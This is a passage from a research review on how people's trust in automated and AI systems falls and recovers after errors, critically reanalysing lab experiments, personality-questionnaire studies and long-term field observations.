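Pharmacists' reactions were similarly uneven from one trial to the next. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, pharmacists rated their trust in an AI that identified pills. A wrong identification changed trust by 15.8 points on average and a correct one by 3.0, and both kinds of change shrank as the pharmacists saw more of them. The standard deviation after an error was 23.6 points, larger than the average. This average and standard deviation could arise if 31% of errors lowered trust by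 51 points and the rest had no effect, but a smoother spread of reactions could also produce them. The published averages pool all the trials, so they do not show whether a few pharmacists reacted strongly every time or most of them reacted strongly occasionally.

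## Experiments on recovery after an error

Some researchers stage an error at a chosen moment and then measure how much trust recovers. They randomly assign who sees the error, so the participants who don't see it show how trust would have changed without the error. This design measures the average fall and recovery well, but it often reveals little about individuals because several of these experiments collected only one to three ratings per person.

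### A bad recommendation from a financial adviser

*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) reports two online experiments in South Korea with adults who had invested in funds. In the first, 189 people read the same recommendation from either certified human experts or an AI adviser. They trusted the AI slightly more (4.79 on a seven-point scale) than the humans (4.44).

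In the second experiment, 294 people received three rounds of advice on hypothetical investments. Half had an AI adviser and half had a human one. Everyone received good advice in round 1. In round 2, about a third received good advice again, while the others learned that the fund their adviser had recommended had lost money. Half of the people who saw this error then read an explanation of what had gone wrong in the market, what the adviser's limits were and how to treat later recommendations.

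The error lowered trust by almost a full point in round 2, and the fall was similar for human and AI advisers. By round 3, trust was higher than at the start in every group:

| Group | People | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 100 | 4.60 | 4.88 | +0.28 |
| Error with explanation | 97 | 4.50 | 4.75 | +0.25 |
| Error without explanation | 97 | 4.55 | 4.73 | +0.18 |

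Han and Ko conclude that explanations repair trust, and the two error groups did differ significantly in how their trust changed over the three rounds. But their average trust was almost the same in round 1, and by round 3 it was only 0.07 points higher in the group that received an explanation, so nearly all of the difference must lie in round 2. If people read the explanation before giving their second rating, it may have reduced their loss of trust. If they read it afterward, that group may have happened to lose more trust in round 2 and so had more to regain. A reviewer of the paper raised a similar doubt, observing that trust seemed to recover fully whether or not people had read an explanation.

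In a later conference abstract, Han and Ko (2026) report that explanations repaired 79% to 92% of the damage to trust, satisfaction and intended reliance. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where trust ended above its starting level, a recovery of more than 100%. The lower figure would make sense if they measured recovery against the group that saw no error, whose trust had also risen.

### What an average recovery can hide

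If average trust falls from 80 to 50 after an error and then climbs back to 71, everyone may have regained 70% of what they lost, or 70% of people may have recovered completely while the other 30% stayed at 50. A smooth curve doesn't show that individuals recovered gradually, because people who each recover in a single step, at different times, also produce a smooth average.

Han and Ko's published statistics allow a rough estimate of how many people ended with less trust than they started with. The changes in trust from round 1 to round 3 had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points without an explanation and 0.8 with one. If these changes followed a bell curve, about 42% of the people who saw an unexplained error ended below their starting level, although the average had fully recovered. The figure is about 37% for people who read an explanation.

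However, by the same calculation, 36% of the people who saw no error also finished lower. Most of the apparent non-recovery is therefore ordinary variation between ratings, and the unexplained error added perhaps six people in every hundred. A count of people who "never recovered" is hard to interpret without the same count from a group that saw no error.

Han and Ko also tried to fit models that gave each person their own rate of change, but the models did not converge. Three ratings per person provided little data for estimating individual rates.

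### Who recovers, and how many people it takes to find out

People who scored higher on a six-question test of financial literacy lost more trust after the error and regained more afterwards. The effect was small. Literacy accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in trust changes left unexplained by other factors, compared with 14% for the error itself. In Han and Ko's model, a person who answered all six questions correctly and one who answered three correctly differed by about 0.28 points.

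People's general trust in AI strongly predicted how much they trusted their adviser overall but not how their trust changed from round to round. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern for propensity to trust. In Han and Ko's experiment, self-rated AI literacy predicted neither the level of trust nor its changes.

Han and Ko had predicted the effect of financial literacy, which makes it more credible. But they tested 13 background characteristics, and how independently people invested had a slightly larger effect, although they had made no prediction about it.

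The 2026 abstract reports 15% to 20% greater recovery among people with high literacy. These people may recover more with or without an explanation, so the result doesn't establish that explanations work better for them. Establishing that would require a test of whether the benefit of an explanation depends on literacy, which Han and Ko's paper doesn't report.

That test would also need far more people. The table shows the approximate sample size needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% threshold. The last column assumes two equal groups, with the correlation present in only one of them.

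| Correlation between a trait and the change in trust | People needed to detect it | People needed to show that it depends on the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 780 | 3,100 |
| 0.12 | 540 | 2,200 |
| 0.20 | 190 | 770 |
| 0.30 | 85 | 330 |

The effect of financial literacy was small, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.12. Only 194 people in the experiment saw an error, so a test of whether explanations help financially literate people more would probably have missed all but a very large difference. Likewise, a null result from 100 or 200 people provides almost no evidence about whether attitudes towards robots, or any other trait, have a modest effect on how well an apology or explanation works.

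### Early errors, late errors and serious errors

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had classified. Participants played either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. For most participants, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. The remaining participants saw no error. Among those who saw one, the error was serious for some and minor for others.

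Average trust on a five-point scale was similar whether the error came first (3.11) or last (3.01). But among people who saw the error last, trust averaged 2.72 after a serious error and 3.35 after a minor one. The interaction between timing and severity was significant (p = 0.005), though the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.08) when Freel and colleagues left out the people who had seen no error.

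These results suggest that people can recover from an early error, but each participant rated trust only once, after the last image, so the evidence comes from comparing different people rather than from watching anyone's trust recover. The most direct comparison, between a serious error at the start and the same kind of error at the end, is not among the significant differences that Freel and colleagues list.

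They also conclude that people forgave late, serious errors more readily in the social media task. Compared with no error, such an error lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military task and 0.55 in the social media task, and only the drop in the military task was significant. This is weak evidence that the tasks differed, because no interaction involving the task was significant. Each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 people.

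The timing of an error had a small effect on trust on average. In the Beta model, the order of successes and failures makes no difference, whereas someone who learns at a high constant rate ends with much lower trust when the error comes last. The average result is closer to the Beta prediction, but it could also come from a mixture of people, some of whom continue to trust the system less after an early error while others react mainly to the most recent outcome.

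Participants' comments suggest such a mixture. One person in the social media task thought the AI was bad after it got the first image wrong, then decided it was surprisingly good. Another participant, whose AI also failed only on the first image, said its later successes meant nothing because it had shown that it could make substantial mistakes. Freel and colleagues measured propensity to trust, expertise and personality, but they did not test whether these traits predicted who forgave the error.

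Findings differ on how the timing of an error affects trust. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* describes a study in which early errors reduced trust more than late ones, even when the AI performed accurately afterwards.

### When a bad system gets better

A system can also be unreliable for a long period and then improve. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked 98 people to judge whether images contained slightly more blue or more orange, with a recommendation from an automated aid. The aid's reliability changed every 50 trials. It rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants rated their trust every ten trials. Trust declined in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving.

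In a second experiment, 49 people started with an aid that was 70% reliable. Their trust rose over the first four blocks, as the aid improved to 100%, and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to regain after a period of low reliability, and they suggest that a system should be about 70% reliable before people start using it.

The 70% figure is less certain than the general finding. In the first block, people with the 70% aid trusted it less than people in the earlier experiment had trusted the 50% aid. A better first impression therefore can't explain the result, and their lower starting trust left more room to rise. Rittenberg and colleagues also recruited this group separately, rather than randomly assigning participants to a starting aid.

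Participants never learned whether the aid was right, so they could judge it only by how often it agreed with them. If a person answers correctly 75% of the time without help, an aid that is right half the time will agree with them on 50% of trials, and a perfect aid on 75%. The perfect aid still contradicts them on one trial in four, and they may count every contradiction as an error. Pareek et al. (2024) make the general point that greater accuracy can restore trust only if users notice it, and that even then trust often doesn't recover fully.

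This may explain why Rittenberg and colleagues found that trust followed the aid's reliability more closely when people were more confident in their own ability. If that confidence was justified, their own answers gave them a better standard for judging the aid. Someone who is right 90% of the time would see the aid's agreement with them rise from 50% to 90% as it improved. The second experiment gave the same result, but it was not fully independent because its analysis reused the group that had started at 50% in the first experiment. Participants rated their confidence repeatedly alongside trust, so it was a changing state as much as a trait.

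Two later experiments from the same laboratory used similar changes in reliability, with 80 people each. The first, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), asked people for an answer before and after they saw the aid's recommendation. Average trust stayed flat in both groups. But when the aid disagreed with them, people became more likely to switch to its answer as it improved and less likely as it deteriorated. These two trends differed significantly from each other, although neither was significant by itself.

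People's reliance on an aid can rise and fall with its reliability even if they don't notice that the aid has changed. When a perfect aid disagrees with a person, the person's first answer is always wrong, and people are probably less sure of their wrong answers and more willing to change them. With a poor aid, many disagreements occur when the person is right and fairly sure of it.

In the second experiment in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told participants the correct answer after every trial. Average trust still did not follow reliability. People who began with the perfect aid trusted the aid more throughout than people who began with the poor one. However, the analysis seems to have treated each person's repeated ratings as if they came from different people, which would make this result look more certain than it is.

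Average trust fell in one of these three experiments and stayed flat in the other two, even though the aid improved from 50% to 100%. This is fairly consistent evidence that trust does not automatically recover after a bad start, even with feedback, but it doesn't show that each person stayed distrustful. A flat average could mean that most people left the slider alone, as many did in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, or that some people's trust rose while other people's fell. The published analyses compare group averages, so they cannot distinguish these possibilities.

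### Errors make people's trust more varied

Researchers can find signs of individual differences even with one rating per person. If an error lowered everyone's trust by the same amount, the average rating would fall but the spread of ratings would stay the same. A wider spread after an error suggests that people reacted differently.

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people play a student choosing courses with a human adviser. For about half of them, the adviser overlooked an invalid choice, and either the adviser or an AI assistant then caught it. Trust in the adviser, measured on a 100-point scale, varied more among people who saw the error (standard deviation 23.9 points) than among people who didn't (16.9 points; p = 0.001).

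Average trust was about 16 points lower with the error, and it varied more from person to person. If people's reactions were unrelated to how much they would otherwise have trusted the adviser, the extra spread implies that those reactions had a standard deviation of about 17 points. If they also followed a bell curve, roughly one person in six would have lost no trust, and another one in six would have lost more than 30 points.

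Part of the extra spread probably comes from the scale. Without an error, average trust was in the low to mid 80s, so many ratings were close to the maximum of 100. A lower average leaves more room for ratings to differ. Kim and colleagues did not measure earlier experience with automation or attitudes to it, so their data can't show who was more forgiving.

This evidence concerns trust in a human expert. The AI assistant never made a mistake, and the spread of trust in it was almost the same whether or not the expert had erred. To apply the comparison to AI errors, researchers would need to repeat it with an assistant that sometimes fails.

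### One error cannot identify an oscillator

An experiment with a single staged error cannot show whether an oscillator learns quickly or rates their trust erratically. A fast learner's trust falls after the error and recovers with the next successes, but an erratic rater who happened to give a low rating just after the error could produce the same pattern.

Several errors at unpredictable times would distinguish fast learners from erratic raters. If an erratic rater's trust drops noticeably on a third of all trials, whatever the system does, a third of such raters would seem to react to a single error. Only about one in 240 would seem to react to all of five well-separated errors, whereas a fast learner's trust should drop every time. Long stretches without errors are just as useful, because a fast learner's trust should climb and stay high during them, while an erratic rater's should keep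 swinging.

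## Questionnaires: personality and expectations as predictors

Personality questionnaires have been better at predicting how much people trust an automated system than how their trust changes. People complete them before using the system, so a good one could help identify who is likely to reject a reliable aid and whose trust is likely to fluctuate. But most studies compare questionnaire scores with a single trust rating, which can't show whether trust has changed.

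### Traits associated with the level of trust

Merritt and Ilgen (2008) reported that people who are outgoing or generally ready to trust tend to trust a new system more at first. Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019), in *Trusting Robocop*, note that the association was clearest before people had much evidence about the system. A trait could therefore affect trust a good deal on the first day of use but have very little effect a month later.

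Gallimore and colleagues report that high expectations of automation went with higher trust in three studies by Lyons and Guznov. They also say that a 2015 questionnaire study by Merritt and colleagues linked all-or-none thinking to higher trust. That would be odd, because people who think a system with any errors is no good should distrust an imperfect aid. They may trust an aid highly until its first error and then lose trust quickly, which could explain the link, but a single trust score would not show that change.

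*Building Contextualized Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Chien and colleagues in which agreeable and conscientious people had more initial trust in automation. Bhat and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Szalma and Taylor for an association between neuroticism and trust. Researchers have linked four of the Big Five traits to the level of trust, but the traits differ from study to study.

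The system's behaviour probably matters more than personality or expectations. In an older meta-analysis of trust in robots that Gallimore and colleagues summarise, the robot's performance was the most important predictor. But the meta-analysis found far fewer studies of differences between people, so it was a weak test of how much those differences matter.

### Anxiety and self-esteem in a self-driving car

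Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2020), in *Scared to Trust?*, looked for an emotional reason why some people trust automation less. Forty-seven people filled in questionnaires about their personality and current mood, spent about five minutes in a simulated car that could drive and overtake by itself on a motorway, and then rated their trust.

| Measured before the drive | Correlation with trust after the drive |
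|---|---|
| Current anxiety | −0.40 |
| Self-esteem | 0.37 |
| Self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to cope with tasks) | 0.29 |
| Depressive symptoms | −0.26 (not significant) |
| Belief that outside forces control one's life | −0.22 (not significant) |

Anxiety accounted for 16% of the variation in trust, but this estimate is rough because it is based on only 47 people. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.13 to −0.62, so the association could be weak or strong.

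Kraus and colleagues propose that low self-esteem makes people anxious about an unfamiliar system, and that the anxiety lowers their trust. Their statistical model is consistent with this sequence. However, participants reported their anxiety before the researchers introduced them to the simulator or the automated car, so some may have been nervous about the experiment itself or having a bad day. The traits also overlapped heavily, and in a model that included all of them, only self-esteem was still significantly associated with anxiety.

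Half of the participants experienced a malfunction during the drive. Comparing them with the other half could show whether anxious people lose more trust after a failure, but with about 23 people in each half, the comparison could detect only a very large difference. The correlations in the table combine both halves and describe only how much trust people had at the end.

### Trust in people and trust in machines

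People who readily trust other people may not readily trust machines. *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* (Tang, Lu and You, 2026) studied 30 young men who had never used automated driving. Those who trusted other people more tended to have less initial trust in automation (a correlation of −0.42). Men with higher neuroticism tended to trust other people more (0.39), and the researchers' model linked neuroticism indirectly to low initial trust in automation through this greater trust in people.

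Both correlations run in a surprising direction, and the sample was small and narrow, so the result needs repeating before anyone builds on it.

Initial trust did not reliably predict what the men did in the simulator. Tang and colleagues compared a semi-automated car, which the driver had to monitor, with a fully automated one. They measured how the men's braking times, ability to tell real hazards from false ones, and attention to the instruments differed between the two cars. None of these differences correlated significantly with initial trust. In a sample of 30, a correlation must exceed about 0.36 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate association.

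Men who trusted other people more braked more slowly in the semi-automated car (p = 0.035), although they had said they trusted automation less. Tang and colleagues call this "social complacency" and treat braking and gaze as measures of trust in the moment, but these are closer to measures of reliance. This is another case in which people's behaviour did not match their stated trust.

### Two experiments with the same questionnaires

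Two studies, one by Bhat and colleagues and one by Chung and Yang, compared the personal characteristics of Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. They used the same questionnaires for the Big Five, propensity to trust and the perfect automation schema, so the choice of questionnaire is unlikely to explain differences between their results. The p-values in the table are for differences among all three groups.

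| Characteristic | Bhat and colleagues (45 people) | Chung and Yang (130 people) |
|---|---|---|
| High expectations | p = 0.006; disbelievers lower than both other groups | p = 0.008; disbelievers lower than both other groups |
| Extraversion | p = 0.011; disbelievers lower than oscillators | p = 0.050; disbelievers lower than oscillators |
| Agreeableness | p = 0.048; disbelievers lowest, but no pair clearly different | No significant difference |
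| Neuroticism | No significant difference | p = 0.046; disbelievers highest, but no pair clearly different |
| Intellect | p = 0.08 | p = 0.029; oscillators higher than disbelievers |
| Propensity to trust | p = 0.06 | No significant difference |
| Conscientiousness | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| All-or-none thinking | No significant difference | No significant difference |
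| Performance expectancy (belief that the system will improve one's work) | Not measured | p = 0.010; disbelievers lower than both other groups |
| Positive mood | Not measured | p = 0.019; oscillators higher than both other groups |
| Masculinity (support for traditional ideas about men and women) | Not measured | p = 0.02; oscillators higher than both other groups |

Disbelievers had lower expectations of automation and were less extraverted than oscillators in both experiments. In their summary, Bhat and colleagues describe disbelievers as less extraverted and less agreeable than both other groups, but their pairwise comparisons support only part of this. The difference in extraversion between disbelievers and Bayesian decision makers was not quite significant (p = 0.061), and neither were the two differences in agreeableness (p = 0.068 and 0.06).

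High expectations and extraversion, the two traits that recurred, had much smaller effects in the second, larger experiment. Based on calculations from the published test results, group membership accounted for about 22% of the variation in high expectations in the first experiment and 7% in the second. For extraversion, the figures were 19% and 5%. Effects often shrink in larger experiments because, in a small sample, only an overestimated effect is large enough to be statistically significant.

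Sample size also helps to interpret the two traits that had an effect in only one study each. If the neuroticism effect is as large as Chung and Yang found, an experiment with 45 people would detect it only about one time in four, so the earlier null result is very weak evidence against it. But an agreeableness effect as large as the one Bhat and colleagues found would almost certainly have shown up among 130 people, so the true effect is probably much smaller or absent.

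All-or-none thinking didn't distinguish the groups in either experiment, even though it should be the trait that matters most after an error. The groups are a poor test of this idea, though, because none is defined by how far trust falls after an error.

### Low expectations predict low trust

Disbelievers' trust ratings are low throughout, so a trait that predicts who becomes a disbeliever mainly predicts the level of trust. The results of both experiments therefore fit the older finding that high expectations go with high trust, and they add little to what is known about how people respond to errors.

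Even the link between expectations and level of trust is weak. In Chung and Yang's experiment, scores for high expectations averaged 1.55 among disbelievers, 1.88 among Bayesian decision makers and 2.14 among oscillators, out of a maximum of 5. Hardly anyone thought automation was nearly perfect, and disbelievers rejected the idea more firmly than the others. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen disbeliever would score lower than a randomly chosen Bayesian decision maker about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if the two groups scored alike.

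Oscillators are the only group that the researchers identified by how trust changed, so their characteristics come closest in these experiments to predicting change. In Chung and Yang's data, oscillators were in a better mood before the task, supported traditional gender roles more and scored higher on extraversion and intellect, though some of these differences appeared only in comparison with disbelievers. There is no obvious reason why this combination would make trust unsteady. Cheerful, outgoing people may simply use a wider range of a rating scale, in which case the traits would predict how people answer questions and not how they learn.

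### Testing 28 characteristics at once

Chung and Yang compared the groups on 28 measures and found significant differences on seven at the usual 5% threshold. If the groups did not differ on any measure, about 1.4 of the 28 tests would still come out significant by chance, on average.

The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 28 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.0018. The smallest p-value in this experiment was 0.008, so no finding is significant after the correction.

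A less strict method limits the expected share of false findings among those a researcher accepts. For a limit of 5%, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.0018, the second smallest with 0.0036, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. None of the seven passes at this limit either. High expectations, performance expectancy, positive mood and masculinity would be the first to pass, but only if the limit rose to about 14%.

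Seven significant results out of 28 are still more than chance would usually produce. If the tests were independent, chance would produce seven or more in fewer than one experiment in 1,000. But they were not independent, because people who expect automation to perform almost perfectly also tend to expect it to help them, and outgoing people tend to be cheerful. One unusual sample of participants can therefore produce several significant results together. The groups probably differ in something, but we can't tell from the data which of the seven differences are real.

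High expectations have better support than the other six because Bhat and colleagues had already found the same difference. They tested only eight traits, and this result narrowly passes even a Bonferroni correction (p = 0.0062, against a threshold of 0.00625). Checking their three significant traits in new data would require only three tests. Chung and Yang's p-value for high expectations (0.008) easily passes a Bonferroni correction for three tests, but their p-value for extraversion (0.050) does not.

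Another problem is that only 14 people were oscillators, compared with 91 in the other group. With groups of these sizes, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations or larger, which is a large difference for a personality trait. A few individuals can also create such a difference. The oscillators' average masculinity score was 2.38, compared with 1.81 for Bayesian decision makers. If two of the 14 oscillators had scored 2.0 instead of 4.5, most of that gap would have disappeared.

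The usual test also assumes that scores vary about equally in every group, and it gives too many false positives when a small group varies much more than a large one. Masculinity scores had a standard deviation of 1.12 among oscillators and 0.67 among Bayesian decision makers. For performance expectancy, the standard deviations were 1.39 among the 25 disbelievers and 0.70 among Bayesian decision makers. Tests that allow for unequal spread, calculated from the published averages, give p-values of about 0.08 and 0.10 for these two differences in average score, before correcting for the number of tests. The difference in high expectations between disbelievers and Bayesian decision makers remains significant, with a p-value of about 0.01.

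### A decision tree that is right 70% of the time

Chung and Yang used the significant characteristics to build a decision tree, a model that sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether their neuroticism score is above a certain value. The tree classified about 70% of people correctly. But 91 of the 130 participants were Bayesian decision makers, so giving everyone that label would also be right 70% of the time, without a questionnaire.

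The tree was much better than that rule at finding the rare groups. It identified 88% of disbelievers and 100% of oscillators, while the simple rule identifies none of either.

These figures match 22 of the 25 disbelievers and all 14 oscillators in the experiment. They could not have come from testing the tree on a fifth of the participants, as researchers often do. A fifth of the sample would be 26 people, including about five disbelievers, and 88% of five is not a whole number. An accuracy of exactly 70% is also impossible with 26 people, since 18 correct answers make 69.2% and 19 make 73.1%.

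If the recalls come from cross-validation, in which a model built from other people's data predicts each person's label, they would be impressive. But they may come from testing the tree on the same people whose data was used to build it. In that case they would show little about new users, because a tree with enough questions can fit almost any group of 130 people.

Chung and Yang's results with another model, a random forest, give a reason to suspect the second explanation. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. Chung and Yang trained theirs on four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the other 26. If the split followed the group sizes, those 26 included 18 Bayesian decision makers, five disbelievers and three oscillators. The forest classified 19 of the 26 correctly, one more than labeling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would have under that split.

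They also reported a weighted F1 score of 0.64. F1 falls when a model misses members of a group or assigns people to that group wrongly. With 19 correct answers, this score is possible only if the forest correctly labelled all 18 Bayesian decision makers and just one of the other eight people.

Yet Chung and Yang also reported that, across everyone in the experiment, the forest identified 20 of 25 disbelievers and 12 of 14 oscillators. The numbers match exactly if the forest correctly classified all 31 disbelievers and oscillators in the data used to build it, and one of the eight outside that data. Its success with these rare groups would then be almost entirely memorisation.

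### Why finding the rare groups could still matter

Overall accuracy counts every mistake equally, which may not suit a designer. If the tree's accuracy and recalls all describe the full sample, it misclassified 36 of the 91 Bayesian decision makers and three disbelievers, for a total of 39 mistakes. Labeling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would also produce 39 mistakes, but it would misclassify all the disbelievers and oscillators.

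Suppose wrongly singling out a Bayesian decision maker does one unit of harm and missing one of these people does five. The simple rule would then do 195 units of harm and the tree about 51. If the tree's recalls held for new people, it would be well worth using, even though about half of those it singled out would be Bayesian decision makers.

Checking whether these findings hold would require a new sample, or at least a stricter analysis of the existing one. Chung and Yang chose their seven characteristics because the groups differed on them among all 130 participants, so the 26 people they set aside to test the forest had already influenced which characteristics it used. A fair test would choose the characteristics without using the test participants. It would also report the average recall across the three groups, which is only 33% for a rule that gives everyone the same label.

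Disbelievers' fitted trust before the first trial was far below that of Bayesian decision makers, so a single question about how much people trust the detector might identify most disbelievers as well as a long personality survey does. Longer questionnaires would be worth using only if they predicted better than that question.

The high accuracy reported in a similar study raises the same issue. Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues had 70 students ride in a simulated car that asked them eight times to take over. For some, half of the requests were false alarms, and for others, the car failed to warn of half of the hazards. Participants rated their trust every 25 seconds. The researchers sorted participants into three profiles, "confident copilots", "myopic pragmatists" and "reluctant automators", and a model assigned people to these profiles with 89% accuracy.

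That result is far better than Chung and Yang's tree, but the model behind it used trust ratings and emotions as well as personality. Predicting people's profiles is much easier with the trust information that separates those profiles than with a personality questionnaire alone. The relevant comparison is how much accuracy the model loses without personality.

### Traits that might predict change

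Propensity to trust has repeatedly predicted the level of trust or belief but not how it changes, including in the picture-memory task and the three-task experiment on an AI assistant. The clearest sign that a personal characteristic can affect how trust changes comes from research on trust between people. Gallimore and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants could keep six dollars or pass the money to a partner, which tripled the amount. The partner could then return half or keep everything.

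Participants didn't know that their partner was a computer program. It returned half in each of the first four rounds and then kept everything in the next two. Women were more likely than men to continue trusting it. In a second experiment, the program kept the money in the first three rounds, and women were more willing than men to trust it again afterwards. The finding may not apply to automation, because participants thought a person had cheated them rather than that a machine had made a mistake.

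Researchers could look for similar effects in trust ratings they already have. They could correlate each trait with how far a person's trust falls after an error, how quickly it recovers and how much it swings, instead of comparing 14 oscillators with everyone else. All 130 of Chung and Yang's participants would then contribute, giving an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.24. Comparing groups is much less efficient. For the same chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between oscillators and Bayesian decision makers, a study would need about 36 oscillators, which would mean recruiting roughly 340 people at the rate in Chung and Yang's sample.

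## Observation of systems in long-term use

Field studies have followed people for months or years, but none has shown whether Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers exist outside the laboratory. Most of their results are averages. Trust in a new workplace system often rises with use, and a person's general attitude to technology seems to matter less once they know the system. In the laboratory, trust ratings tend to level off within 100 trials. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure trust and reliance immediately after use. Only longer studies can show whether trust keeps changing later.

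### Ten months with a new invoice system

In August 2020, a large German public university replaced paper invoices with an electronic system. Researchers surveyed the employees who had to use it, first about a month before the launch, then shortly afterwards, and again after five and ten months. Of 1,176 eligible employees, 313 answered at least one survey.

Average trust before the launch was 3.85 on a seven-point scale, and it rose by about a third of a point in the first weeks. It then changed little until the fifth month and rose again by the tenth. In the Beta model, each new experience changes trust less than the one before, so steady use alone would not produce a second rise. The university held extra training in that period, which may explain the second rise, but the researchers had no untrained group for comparison.

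The researchers fitted a growth model in which each person had their own starting trust and growth in trust. Starting trust varied widely, with a standard deviation of about one point. Growth did not vary significantly between people (p = 0.14), so everyone's trust seems to have changed in much the same way.

The estimated standard deviation of growth in trust was 0.47 points, larger than the average growth of 0.34. If growth followed a bell curve with these values, about 24% of employees would have lost trust even though the average rose. The study had too little data to tell whether people really differed that much.

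The model also assumed that everyone's path had the same shape and differed only in size and direction. If an employee's trust fell after a lost invoice in the third month and recovered by the fifth, the model could not represent that dip and recovery, and the surveys would probably have missed it too.

Propensity to trust predicted trust before the launch (standardised coefficient 0.22) but not at any of the three later surveys (0.06, 0.06 and 0.02). The researchers concluded that people rely on their general attitude until they have experience of the system. This is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the change. Propensity was the only predictor in the model before the launch, while the later models also included seven ratings of the system and the support around it, such as how reliable and easy to use it seemed. If trusting people see a system as more reliable, and therefore trust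 it more, controlling for perceived reliability hides part of the effect of propensity. A fairer test would use propensity alone at all four surveys.

Trust and reliance also became less closely connected. The researchers measured reliance by how much people had cut back on copying and printing invoices, a step the new system had made unnecessary. People who trusted the system more had cut back more shortly after the launch and at five months, but the relationship was no longer significant at ten months. The researchers suggest that not printing had become a habit by then. A long-standing user's behaviour may therefore reveal less about their trust than a new user's does.

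### Rising, stable and falling trust in four companies

In *Building trust in workplace information systems*, Müller, Nohe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 157 employees four times while their companies introduced new systems. Trust rose steadily among some employees, stayed level among others and fell steadily among the rest.

These paths describe companies, not types of people. Müller and colleagues used a multigroup model, which estimates an average path for each group that the researchers define in advance, in this case the four companies. Two of the three paths must each come from a single company. A company's average could have stayed level because nobody's trust changed, or because rises in some people's trust offset falls in others'.

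The companies may also have differed mainly in the quality of their systems. Employees in companies where trust rose rated both the system and the support around it higher than employees elsewhere did. Only the system ratings were associated with trust at every survey. Falling trust among employees with a bad system could be good calibration, and is weak evidence of how readily they forgive errors.

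### Users disagree about what counts as a failure

People who use automation at work decide for themselves which events count as errors, whereas in a laboratory the researcher decides. Two users can draw opposite conclusions from the same event.

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) covers about 200 hours of tests of a small aeroplane that can fly with or without a pilot. The autopilot taxied more gently than a human pilot would. Flight test engineers saw the system performing as designed, but the test pilot could find its performance unsatisfactory and sometimes took over. In the Beta model, the engineers would record a success and the pilot might record a failure, so their trust would diverge even if both weighed successes and failures identically.

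Wang and colleagues also distinguish a person's trust from the level of trust a situation requires. They say a person intervenes when the required level rises above their actual trust. An impatient pilot might take over during taxiing without having lost trust. During take-off, the required level rose with the risk, and the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the autopilot. Someone watching only the pilot's behaviour could easily mistake a response to greater risk for a loss of trust.

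The evidence for these trust curves is thin. Two pilots and three engineers reconstructed their trust afterwards from videos and flight data, using clues that included how often the pilot had disengaged the autopilot. The curves therefore aren't independent evidence that low trust caused the disengagements.

Fighter pilots' experience with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) shows how much the explanation of a fault can matter. The system takes control and pulls the aircraft up when it predicts a crash into the ground. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), one pilot expected that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single mistake.

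Pilots who used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) in service seem to have been forgiving of its faults. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed US Air Force F-16 pilots during the first year of study. The pilots generally trusted the system but kept a healthy scepticism. They attributed faults to hardware problems and knew that the system had saved lives. A pilot who blames a faulty component may hardly change their opinion of how well the system judges when to pull up, whereas an unnecessary pull-up would be harder to excuse. The interviews do not show how any one pilot's trust changed from one fault to the next.

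Long experience can also build trust in a system whose flaws are well known. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports on interviews with logistics experts, some of whom had used an AI planning system since its introduction several years earlier. They could clearly describe its flaws, yet had come to trust it. Frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted the growth of this trust, because the experts found the system harder to understand and control.

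Müller and colleagues, by contrast, list continuous improvement among the ways companies built trust. An update can fix an error but also make a user's experience with the old version less useful. Neither study measured whether fast learners adapted to new versions more easily than other users.

The logistics experts also sometimes overrode decisions they knew were correct, to protect their colleagues' well-being. Counting overrides would have made them look distrustful of the planning system, although they were pursuing a goal it did not serve.

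### Drivers and partial automation

Partly automated cars control their speed and steering, but the driver must keep watching the road. Researchers have observed people using such cars for weeks, but have mostly recorded what drivers do rather than how much they trust the car.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, studied drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist for a month. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that, on average, drivers were more than twice as likely to become disengaged at the end of the month as at the start.

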